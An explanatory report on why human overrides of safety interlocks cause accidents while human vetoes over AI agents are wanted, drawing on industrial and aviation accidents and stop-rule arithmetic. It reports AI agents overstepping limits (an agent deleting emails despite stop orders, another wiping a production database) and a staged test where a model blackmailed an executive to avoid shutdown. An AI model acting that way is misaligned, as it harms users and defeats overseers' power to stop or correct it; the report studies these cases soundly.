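# Overriding a safety interlock and vetoing an AI: why the safe choice changes sides

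## What is the difference between overriding an interlock and vetoing an AI?

A safety interlock is an automatic device that blocks or halts an operation when a set danger condition arises. An override is a human decision to cancel, block or disable that protection. A veto over an AI system is a human decision to stop an action the system has proposed or already begun. In both cases, a person and an automatic system disagree about whether to carry on, and the person prevails. But safety engineers want operators to be slow to override an interlock, while people who worry about advanced AI want the human veto to be strong and easy to use.

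### Interlocks and what they protect

The lock that keeps a washing machine door shut during a spin is an interlock. It prevents harm ranging from water on the floor to crushed fingers (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Factory machines also have interlocks. According to J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding*, opening an interlocked guard cuts the power or disengages the drive, which stops the moving parts.

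American trains carry a more elaborate version called positive train control. Congress required it in 2008 on major passenger and freight lines, after a collision in California killed 25 people. The system continuously calculates a train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the slope and curve of the track. The system first warns the engineer, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). If the engineer does not respond in time, it applies the brakes, and it can make an emergency application if ordinary braking will not be enough. The crew cannot cancel any of these steps, and the brakes release only after the train has come to a full stop.

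The logic inside many interlocks is much simpler. Mary Ann Lundteigen, an engineering professor in Norway, describes a typical one in a companion text, *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026). A sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a controller compares the reading with a fixed threshold, and a valve closes once the reading passes it. The circuit doesn't take into account why the pressure rose or the consequences of a shutdown. Standards also require the interlock to be independent enough from the rest of the plant that a fault elsewhere does not disable it.

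The valve brings about a safe state, meaning a condition in which people can leave the system without it causing the harm they are guarding against. For a train or a washing machine, that means standing still. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil and gas facility shuts down, but some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run away. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water flowing, and an aircraft in trouble flies on to the nearest suitable airport. Sometimes no single state is safe in every situation (an airbag that inflates during ordinary driving can make the driver lose control), so designers choose the state that suits the most critical situation.

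A protective act is any step that moves a system toward its safe state. Usually the step is a halt, but in a reactor it may be adding water. Someone who turns that water off is overriding a protective act, just like someone who holds a valve open.

An override can be a legitimate part of maintenance. Technicians who test a pressure sensor on a running plant first inhibit its output so that the test does not stop production. IEC 61508, the main international standard for these systems, allows this but requires the plant to monitor every such outage, and operators must keep substitute precautions in place until the protection is restored. The overrides that lead to accidents are those that block a protective action when a real danger requires it.

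### Vetoes, shutdowns and misaligned AI

The AI systems that make a veto necessary are agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, works out to some extent by itself what to do, and acts towards a goal the user has set. An agent with access to the user's accounts can carry out a bad idea itself, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice leaves the user to decide whether to follow it.

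In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent was instructed to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until Yue told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent orders from a phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting, so Yue ran to the computer it was working on.

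If the agent had presented its list and waited, Yue could have refused, which is the simplest form of veto. The orders from the phone were also vetoes, but they were aimed at an action already under way, and they failed. The only option left was shutdown, which halts the whole AI system, whereas a veto leaves the agent running and able to do something else. Both need time to take effect, and there may be very little. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and the backups in about nine seconds.

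*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act's "override" is what this report calls a veto. A safety engineer would not call it an override, because it doesn't cancel a protective action.

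Shutdown also varies in scale. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji compare disconnecting a single chip with cutting power to an entire data center, and note that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research center on AI safety at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the switch people usually picture, a big one on a factory wall, is for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Some legislators now want to require one.

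Agents already overstep often enough in tests to make these precautions relevant today. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four AI models through 286 tasks in several configurations and found that the agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. This figure is not an estimate of the rate in daily use, because the researchers built realistic pressures into the tasks and deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible. But it suggests that a plain-language instruction is a weak barrier on its own. Letting the models reason more made almost no difference to the overall rate.

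The deeper reason for wanting a veto is that an AI system may be misaligned. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses the word broadly, for any behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended, including mistakes as minor as advising someone to walk to a car wash. The argument for a veto mostly concerns the narrower case of an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In one staged experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model read fictional emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. CSIS adds that studies have not shown that deployed models hold lasting goals hostile to human control.

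Yue's agent was probably not misaligned in the narrower sense. Most likely, the instruction to wait dropped out of its working memory as it condensed a very large inbox. But a person watching messages disappear can't quickly tell whether the agent has lost an instruction or has an unwanted goal, and has the same reason to veto it in either case.

### Two ways to be wrong

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* describes two ways a safety system can fail. It can fail to act when there is a real danger, or it can act when there is none. Any person or machine with the power to stop something can make the same two errors. A missed stop means continuing when the protective act was needed. A false stop means taking the protective act when continuing would have been harmless, as when a fire detector mistakes reflected sunlight for flames. Cooling water that floods in for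 no reason is also a false stop, because a protective act need not be a halt.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including handling an inbox and arranging an airport trip. Eleven actions served the goals the participants had been given, and seven went beyond them. The actions that mattered most spent money, sent or published information, deleted something or opened private data. Blocking a payment the trip required would be a false stop, while letting the agent read private records it didn't need would be a missed stop.

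False stops can do harm, although IEC 61508 classes unneeded activations as "safe failures" because they normally leave the equipment in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, stress on components, and extra danger during the restart as consequences. Repeated false alarms also reduce people's confidence in the system, and an operator who has stopped believing an alarm is likely to override it when the danger is real.

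Reducing missed stops tends to increase false stops, and vice versa. If a pipeline has two shutdown valves and either can stop the flow, a missed stop requires both to fail. This is much less likely than one failing, provided they do not share a cause of failure. But a false stop requires only one valve to close by mistake, which happens about twice as often with two valves as with one. Engineers call this arrangement one-out-of-two voting, in which either party, human or machine, can trigger the protective act alone. Under two-out-of-two voting, both parties must call for the protective act, so false stops become rarer and missed stops more common.

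### The four cases

When one of the parties is a person and the other an automatic system, there are four possible combinations.

| Case | Automatic system | Person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Calls for the protective act | Wants to go on | Pressure in a tank passes the threshold, and an operator blocks the valve from closing |
| Veto | Set to go on | Calls for the protective act | An agent starts deleting a mailbox, and its owner orders it to stop |
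| Both say stop | Calls for the protective act | Calls for the protective act | A gas detector trips, and the control room orders a shutdown too |
| Both say go | Set to go on | Wants to go on | Normal running, or a danger that neither has detected |

Agreeing with an AI's decision doesn't prove that the decision is safe. Wang and colleagues report that an agent from the software company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, so nobody had a reason to veto it, and the fault went out in more than 170 applications.

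The well-known interlock accidents belong in the override row. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators cut back emergency cooling water that an automatic system had started. The human check on a misaligned AI belongs in the veto row, because the agent is about to act and somebody says no. But the veto row also includes cases without AI. Norwegian rules require offshore platforms to have manual emergency shutdown buttons at strategic points, and Lundteigen mentions the control room, the helicopter deck and the area near the lifeboats. A worker who smells gas and presses one of these buttons before any detector has reacted belongs in the veto row too.

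### The puzzle

Deference means letting another party's judgment prevail when it conflicts with one's own. In the override accidents, the device was right, the operators were confident but mistaken, and everyone would have been safer if the operators had left it alone. Those accidents seem to be a reason to defer to the machine. An AI veto seems to require deferring to the person instead, because the machine may be working toward something nobody asked for. Someone who applied the lesson of the accidents to supervising an AI agent might conclude that the responsible choice was not to use the veto.

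There are several possible explanations for the difference, and they do not all lead to the same advice. The machines may be too different for a common rule, since comparing a pressure with a threshold is a far smaller job than running someone's business affairs. The famous accidents may also be a biased sample. Inquiries seldom examine operators who correctly override a faulty interlock, so a fairer record would have to include the cases in which the automation was wrong. Or it may matter less who prevails than whether they prevail in favor of stopping or continuing, and the better choice between those depends partly on the arithmetic of false and missed stops.

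The human veto may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Stopping an agent halfway through a task could itself do harm, and the people who hold the veto may use it too rarely or too late. A capable system might also have reasons not to accept it. Even if the veto works well today, it may not always do so. If AI systems become right much more often than their supervisors, a supervisor who vetoes one may, like the operator who shut off the cooling water, be overriding a system that was right.

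## In past accidents, who was right when people and automation disagreed?

The operators who cut back the cooling water at Three Mile Island thought they were protecting the reactor. Most people in the other well-known cases were in a similar position. Their instruments, training or orders gave them a different picture of the danger from the one the automation was acting on, and they had little time to work out which was correct. In three of the seven cases below, the automation was right and people acted against it. In three others, it was wrong, and the outcome depended on whether anyone stopped it. Investigators later withdrew most of the claim, still found in popular accounts, that the Chernobyl operators switched off protections that would have saved them.

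### When the automation was right

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve then failed to close, and the water cooling the fuel began to escape through it.

About two minutes into the incident, the pressure fell low enough to start the emergency pumps, which force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Adding water was the protective action. The chain reaction had already stopped, but the fuel was still giving off heat, so the reactor had to be full of water as well as shut down to be safe. A few minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the other back to a fraction of its flow.

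They did this because of a misleading gauge. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. The valve at the top of the tank was stuck open, so water surged into the tank while the reactor was running short. A light on the panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water, and about half of the core melted.

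The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concludes that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it does not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, and goes on to examine what had confused the operators. Their override moved the reactor away from its safe state, though they had reasons that seemed good to them at the time.

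The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, involved TCAS, a device on airliners that detects nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are about to come too close, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have to carry out the advice themselves, so TCAS is weaker than an interlock, but it does call for a protective action. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the safe state is enough vertical distance between them.

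On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were converging at about 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. For years, the company running the control center had let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. At 21:34:49 the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. He took almost eight seconds to give the instruction. At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS advised that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, and the Boeing's pilots descended.

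In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether they should descend. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, but the controller repeated the order, the instructor acknowledged it, and the descent steepened again. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a command for a stronger climb, and the copilot repeated that the command was to climb. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people aboard.

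The Tupolev's crew had the other aircraft on their display and had been discussing it for more than a minute before the first warning. But they did not know that its pilots had received the opposite advice and were following it. The controller didn't know either, since the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was on their right, when it was on their left.

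The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below the level at which both had been cruising, so the Tupolev would probably have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at that level. The controller's plan and the TCAS plan could each have worked if both crews had followed it, but the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. BFU listed the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause, but also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators have since told pilots to follow TCAS.

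In the third case, a train driver turned off the automatic protection half an hour before it was needed. The Puyuma Express, a tilting train in Taiwan, has a system that brakes the train if it exceeds the speed limit and the driver doesn't brake. Drivers could turn this system off with a switch. On 21 October 2018, the compressors that supply the train's air system kept cutting out. Each time the air pressure fell too far, the train lost power, and sometimes a parking brake also came on.

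The driver blamed the train protection for these faults and switched it off at 16:17:55, according to the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates official misconduct. The train derailed 31 minutes later, at 16:49:27, after entering a curve at 141 km/h, where the limit was 75 km/h. Eighteen passengers died.

In its final findings, Taiwan's transport safety board said the protection had been working properly (Taipei Times, 2020). The fault was in the compressors, where dirt had built up on the coolers. The manufacturer's manual required drivers to stop at once if the air pressure fell below 6.5 bar, but the railway had not given its Puyuma drivers the material they needed to learn this. The driver was also under great pressure to keep going, because the train was already late and the dispatchers advised carrying on as long as it would run.

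The driver asked to stop at one point. According to the Control Yuan, a stationmaster on the radio thought the request was about a passenger on the wrong train, and the driver failed to correct the mistake. The dispatcher refused permission, so the driver kept trying to drive and repair the train at the same time, and was still talking to a technician about a circuit breaker seconds before the curve.

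Nobody in the control center knew the protection was off. After a fatal accident in 2007, in which another driver had switched off the protection without good reason, the railway decided to alert dispatchers automatically whenever a driver did this. The manufacturer delivered the Puyuma trains with the wire for this alert unconnected. The railway left the alert out of its acceptance tests, and the fault persisted for six years. Dispatchers had also come to distrust the alert system because it sent so many needless messages.

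At the time of the override, the protection was not commanding the brakes to apply. The disagreement came later, when the train approached the curve with the protection off. The Control Yuan later concluded that working protection would have forced the train to slow and prevented the derailment. A week before the accident, the same driver had taken the same service through the same curve with the protection on. The driver braked rather late, a warning sounded, and the train slowed and passed safely.

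### Why Chernobyl is a different case

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while operators were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. That August, Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules and that several protections had been out of action. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, found this explanation plausible and based its first report on it.

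The panel then received evidence that the Soviet account had left out. Its revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is usually known as INSAG-7. It reconsiders each protection that the operators had supposedly disabled. (A "trip" is an automatic shutdown.)

| Protection | What the operators did | The panel's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | Isolated it the previous afternoon, with the chief engineer's approval, because the test plan required it | No effect on the accident, but running for about 11 hours without it showed a poor attitude to safety |
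| Trip on low water in the steam drums | Left only the lower of two trip levels active | The remaining level gave protection throughout |
| Trip on loss of both turbines | Blocked it at 00:43, as normal procedures required at low power | The trip might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner |

In 1986 the panel wrote that the turbine trip would have saved the reactor by inserting the control rods as soon as the turbine stopped. But Nuclear Engineering International, a trade journal, estimates that blocking the trip probably did no more than delay the accident by 39 seconds. By that stage, inserting the rods was itself likely to be dangerous.

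A control rod slows the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When operators raised a rod, the graphite kept water out of the space the absorbing part had left, so moving the rod had a larger effect on the reaction and gave them more control.

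When a rod started from its highest position, its graphite displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and the same below. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. That part of the core lost an absorber before the rod's own absorbing section could reach it, so the reaction there sped up. Engineers call this effect "positive scram"; a scram is an emergency insertion of the rods.

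The rods were also slow. Water in their narrow channels resisted them, and a full insertion took 18 seconds. Nuclear Engineering International gives their top speed as 0.4 meters a second, at which the graphite would have taken about three seconds to travel through the 1.25 meters of water. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on at 01:23:43. The timing fits the rod explanation but doesn't prove it.

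Another possibility is that steam alone started the surge. In this reactor, steam bubbles in the cooling water could speed up the reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. More water was boiling because the pumps were slowing down as part of the test. The IAEA panel thought the rods probably contributed decisively but accepted that nobody may ever know for certain. It also argued that the answer hardly mattered, since a shutdown system that could cause such an accident was unacceptable either way.

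Both effects would have been less dangerous with more of the rods partly inserted. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core during hours at reduced power, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods to keep the reaction going. Their procedures required a shutdown if the equivalent of 15 or fewer rods remained in the core. Later calculations put the number at eight just before the test. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They also thought the limit was for keeping the power evenly spread, and didn't realize that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

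No automatic trip enforced that limit, so the operators had no interlock to override at the point where a protective act would have mattered most. The designers had a warning in 1983, when engineers observed positive scram while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

INSAG-7 still faults the operators, calling their critical actions "most ill judged". They could not reach the planned 700 megawatts of thermal power, so they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at 200. Continuing with the rods withdrawn took the reactor further from its safe state. They pressed the stop button to reach that state, but doing so probably made matters worse. Chernobyl is therefore a poor example of people overriding a machine that was right. It is better evidence that a stop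 button can fail or do harm if the system is already in a condition its designers did not prepare for.

### When the automation was wrong

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, partly because the new model's larger engines changed how it handled with the nose high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. When pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped.

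Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. The pilots' manual had not mentioned MCAS, so the crew did not know it existed.

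Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines that pilots should respond by cutting the power to the tailplane motor and turning a wheel by hand. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the wheel against the force of the air. They appear from the flight data to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

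In both crashes the pilots were right to resist the automation. It was taking the aircraft away from its safe state, which in flight means staying under control at a safe height and speed. The pilots tried to veto that action, but they had no veto that they understood and could carry out in the time available. Some of the American investigators thought the Ethiopian crew's handling of speed had also contributed. That criticism is reasonable, but the automation's action was still wrong.

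The Patriot cases are different because the people involved did not object. Patriot is an American air-defense missile system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery had received no valid identification signal from the jet.

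The soldiers had about a minute to decide. If the classification had been correct, waiting could have killed them. A British board of inquiry found that their training had focused on recognizing general types of threat and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, covering weapons from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

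In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a person could not keep up. But during the war there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With up to 60 Patriot units watching the sky, there were millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could be expected to result in a death. Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. Operators who had learned to distrust every classification might have let one through.

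Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of a person who correctly rejected a machine's output. He was a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center on the night of 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. He had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

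*Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, Carnegie Council, 2021) attributes Petrov's decision to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis. He also had specific reasons for doubt: the satellite system was new, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike. But he later put the odds of a real attack at about even and admitted he had never been sure. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed the alarm, and historians would describe it as a disastrous failure to trust the equipment.

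Leins and Kaspersen say that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, which is roughly how long an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. In practice he had less, because Soviet leaders would have needed some of that time to respond, but he still had far more than the Tupolev's crew. His case is also less well documented than the other six. No public inquiry tested the story at the time, and it rests largely on what Petrov and a retired general said years later. Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed warning. It seems well established that the warning was false and that Petrov's report made a nuclear response less likely.

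### The seven cases compared

The table sorts the cases by where the automation's output would have taken the system. The judgment depends on what investigators learned afterwards.

| Case | Output of the automation | What people did | Effect of the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Toward the safe state: add cooling water | Cut the water back | Away from it |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Toward: Tupolev to climb | Followed the controller and descended | Away |
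| Puyuma, 2018 | Toward: would have braked before the curve | Switched the protection off half an hour earlier | Away |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Unclear: no trip enforced the limit on withdrawn rods | Continued the test, then pressed the shutdown button | Away while they continued; the button probably made things worse |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Away: push the nose down on a false reading | Resisted, but could not stop it for long enough | Toward, but it failed |
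| Patriot, 2003 | Away: treat friendly aircraft as missiles to shoot down | In the Tornado case, accepted the classification and fired | Away |
| Petrov, 1983 | Away: report an attack that was not happening | Reported a malfunction | Toward |

Always deferring to the automation would have prevented the accidents in the first three rows, but not the 737 MAX or Tornado accidents, and it might have been catastrophic in Petrov's case. Always deferring to the person is no better as a rule.

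Every one of these systems, including the ones that were wrong, had some protective purpose. Patriot protects soldiers from missiles, and the satellites were there to prevent a surprise attack. Boeing did not regard MCAS as a device for preventing stalls, but lowering the nose is what a pilot should do when the wing really is at too steep an angle. So people could not have worked out whether the automation was right from its protective purpose, or from the type of action involved. Adding water protected one reactor, climbing would have protected the Tupolev, and on the 737 MAX the right course was to switch something off and keep flying.

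### What accident records leave out

The table can't show how often people are wrong when they disagree with automation. They were wrong in about half the rows, but these are famous cases, and people died in five of them. Investigators start from an accident and ask whether an override contributed to it. Someone deciding whether to allow overrides needs to know how often an override leads to an accident, which requires also counting the overrides that didn't.

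Suppose drivers on a railway switch off their train protection 50 times in a year, and one of those trains derails. The accident file contains one override and one derailment. It would contain the same if there had been 5,000 overrides and still one derailment, although each override would then be a hundred times less risky. However many accidents investigators study, they can't work out the accident rate per override without knowing the total number of overrides.

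Some of the missing events became known only by chance. In September 1977, 18 months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. Few people would have heard of the Davis-Besse event if investigators had not looked for precedents after the later accident.

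Other cases stay hidden because the people involved have reasons to hide them. In August 2019, less than a year after the Puyuma derailment, another Taiwanese driver missed a station, switched off the train protection without telling the control center, and reversed the train faster than the rules allowed. No accident resulted and staff on the scene kept quiet. The Control Yuan reports that the incident emerged only after someone informed on them. The railway's alert system might have provided a count of such events, but its log contained so many needless messages that it would have been a poor guide.

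A protection can also be off without anyone having decided to override it. WMSC oversees safety on Washington's Metrorail. Its *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station November 14 2024* (2025) describes two operators who drove a train without noticing that its protection was inactive, one of them while carrying passengers. Investigators who knew only the switch's position could easily mistake such a case for a deliberate override.

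Even less is recorded about overrides that were correct. The evening before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault. They cut the power to the tailplane motor, adjusted the tailplane by hand and landed safely. They knew no more about MCAS than the crew who died the next morning. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention that they had used the cut-out switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots learned how serious the problem had been. Investigators reconstructed that flight because the aircraft crashed on its next one. If the mechanics had replaced the faulty sensor overnight, there would probably be no public record that the first crew had successfully overridden a dangerous automatic system.

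The record of vetoes has a similar gap. When a supervisor stops something that would have been harmless, it usually causes a delay and some annoyance, but no inquiry. Petrov became famous for rejecting a warning that proved false. Historians are much less likely to mention officers who passed on false warnings that their superiors then dismissed, or operators who stopped a process for no good reason and restarted it an hour later.

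## Does safety depend on who decides, or on which way the decision goes?

An operator who overrides an interlock and a company that abolishes the human veto over its AI each remove a party that could have stopped the operation. A single rule might therefore explain both cases. Either the person or the machine can trigger the protective act alone, but both must agree before the operation continues, so neither can cancel the other's stop. Under this rule, who decides matters less than whether the decision is to stop or continue.

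Simple arithmetic supports the rule in many situations, but only if false stops do fairly little harm. The rule can't help when nobody knows which action is protective.

### The threshold for stopping

Suppose that continuing is harmful with probability p. Let H be the loss from a missed stop and S the loss from a false stop. Someone who continues has an expected loss of p × H. Someone who stops loses S only if continuing would have been harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × S. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which rearranges to:

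p > S / (S + H)

If failing to stop when there is danger is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of danger is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. A person who is 99.5% sure that continuing is safe should still stop. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and it makes sense to do whatever is more likely to be right.

The formula doesn't depend on who estimated p, so a person and a machine with the same evidence, facing the same losses, should stop at the same point.

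*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents that rely on information they stored earlier. A gate lets the agent proceed only if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from holding back. The gate also caps the probability of a large loss, because the average can be low even when the chance of disaster is too high. A further calculation is used to determine whether another check is worthwhile. Checking again is often the best option in practice, because a person who vetoes an action can usually look into it and approve it later.

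### Combining two imperfect judgments

In practice nobody knows p. A person and a machine each look for signs of danger and each make mistakes, so someone has to decide how to combine their judgments. Engineers have long faced this problem with sensors and valves. Kohda (1983) wrote a dissertation on the best logic for combining sensors that can either miss a danger or report one that isn't there.

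One-out-of-two and two-out-of-two voting are special cases of k-out-of-n voting, in which any k of n devices can trigger a stop. This means k mistaken devices can trigger a false stop. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that at least n − k + 1 devices must therefore not signal a stop if a false one is to be avoided. Lowering k makes the system better at catching dangers but worse at avoiding false stops.

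*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) provides equations for the size of this effect. Suppose each device produces a false stop once in ten years and takes a day to repair, and 10% of these faults have a shared cause that affects all the devices at once. The equations give a false stop every five years if either of two devices can stop the plant, and about every hundred years if both must signal a stop. Nearly all the false stops in the second case come from shared causes.

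Two-out-of-three voting also gives about one false stop a century, and it still works if one device fails to detect a danger. Ye's example system uses it for three pressure sensors on a gas line. Once two of them read 48 bar, the system closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow. So the system needs two of the three sensors to detect a danger, but only one working valve to stop the gas.

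Giving an operator the power to override an interlock changes the voting rule. If the operator can cancel every automatic stop and has no separate way to stop the plant, a stop takes effect only when the interlock triggers it and the operator doesn't cancel it. This is two-out-of-two voting, even if the plant's documents describe the interlock as a safeguard that acts on its own.

### A worked example

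In this example, an action has a 1% chance of being harmful. Failing to stop a harmful action causes a loss of 1,000 units, and stopping a harmless one causes a loss of 1. The machine's stop is either an interlock's automatic trip or an AI agent's own decision to hold back. The machine misses 5% of harmful actions and stops 2% of harmless ones, while the person misses 20% and stops 5%. The example assumes for now that their errors are independent. These rates are illustrative, and real people may do better or worse.

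If either can stop the action, a dangerous action goes ahead only when both miss the danger, which happens 5% × 20% = 1% of the time. The expected loss from missed stops is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.10 per action. At least one of them stops a harmless action 6.9% of the time, which adds about 0.07 to the expected loss.

| Who can stop the action | Dangers missed | Harmless actions stopped | Expected loss per action |
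|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1% | 6.9% | 0.17 |
| The machine alone | 5% | 2% | 0.52 |
| The person alone | 20% | 5% | 2.05 |
| Only both together | 24% | 0.1% | 2.40 |

Removing the human veto triples the expected loss, from 0.17 to 0.52, while letting the person cancel the machine's stops raises it to 2.40. Both changes remove a way of stopping, but the second does more harm because the machine is better than the person at detecting danger.

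People often mean the third row when they say that a human should have the final say. In this example its loss is 2.05, more than the 0.99 from stopping every action without looking. An action the person has approved still has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, about twice the threshold. The first row gives both the person and the machine a final power to refuse.

A person who uses the veto in this example is usually wrong about the danger. When the machine would go ahead and the person vetoes, the action is harmful less than 1% of the time, so the person blocks about 120 harmless actions for each harmful one. The veto is still worthwhile, because those 120 false stops add up to a loss of 120, while the harmful action would have caused a loss of 1,000. When the machine stops and the person wants to go on, the action is harmful about 9% of the time. The person is usually right that the action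 is harmless, but still wrong to override, because 9% is far above the threshold. So counting how often each party is right, as people tend to do after an accident, is a poor way to decide who should be able to stop what.

### What silence should mean

A stopping rule also needs a default for when no signal arrives. Most alarms work on the principle of "go unless shown unsafe", so people carry on unless the alarm sounds. A broken alarm is also silent, so people carry on then too. On the Puyuma trains, an unconnected wire stopped the alert from reaching dispatchers for six years, and the silence looked the same as normal running.

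Inagaki and Ikebe (1988), in *A mathematical analysis of human-machine interface configurations for a safety monitoring system*, compared this kind of warning with a system that can also report that the plant is safe. They proved that the second design is better at avoiding catastrophic accidents. With that design, a missing message can be a reason to stop, so a dead sensor is no longer mistaken for a sign of safety. If the Puyuma trains had continuously reported that their protection was on, the unconnected wire would have been obvious on the first day.

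The stricter principle, which Japanese machine-safety engineers call "safety confirmation", allows a machine to run only if doing so is shown to be safe. Sugimoto, Umezaki and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Structure of Safety Control System* that a safeguard should stop the machine if the machine fails. They were responding to accidents on industrial machines that had become much more reliable but whose safeguards still broke down.

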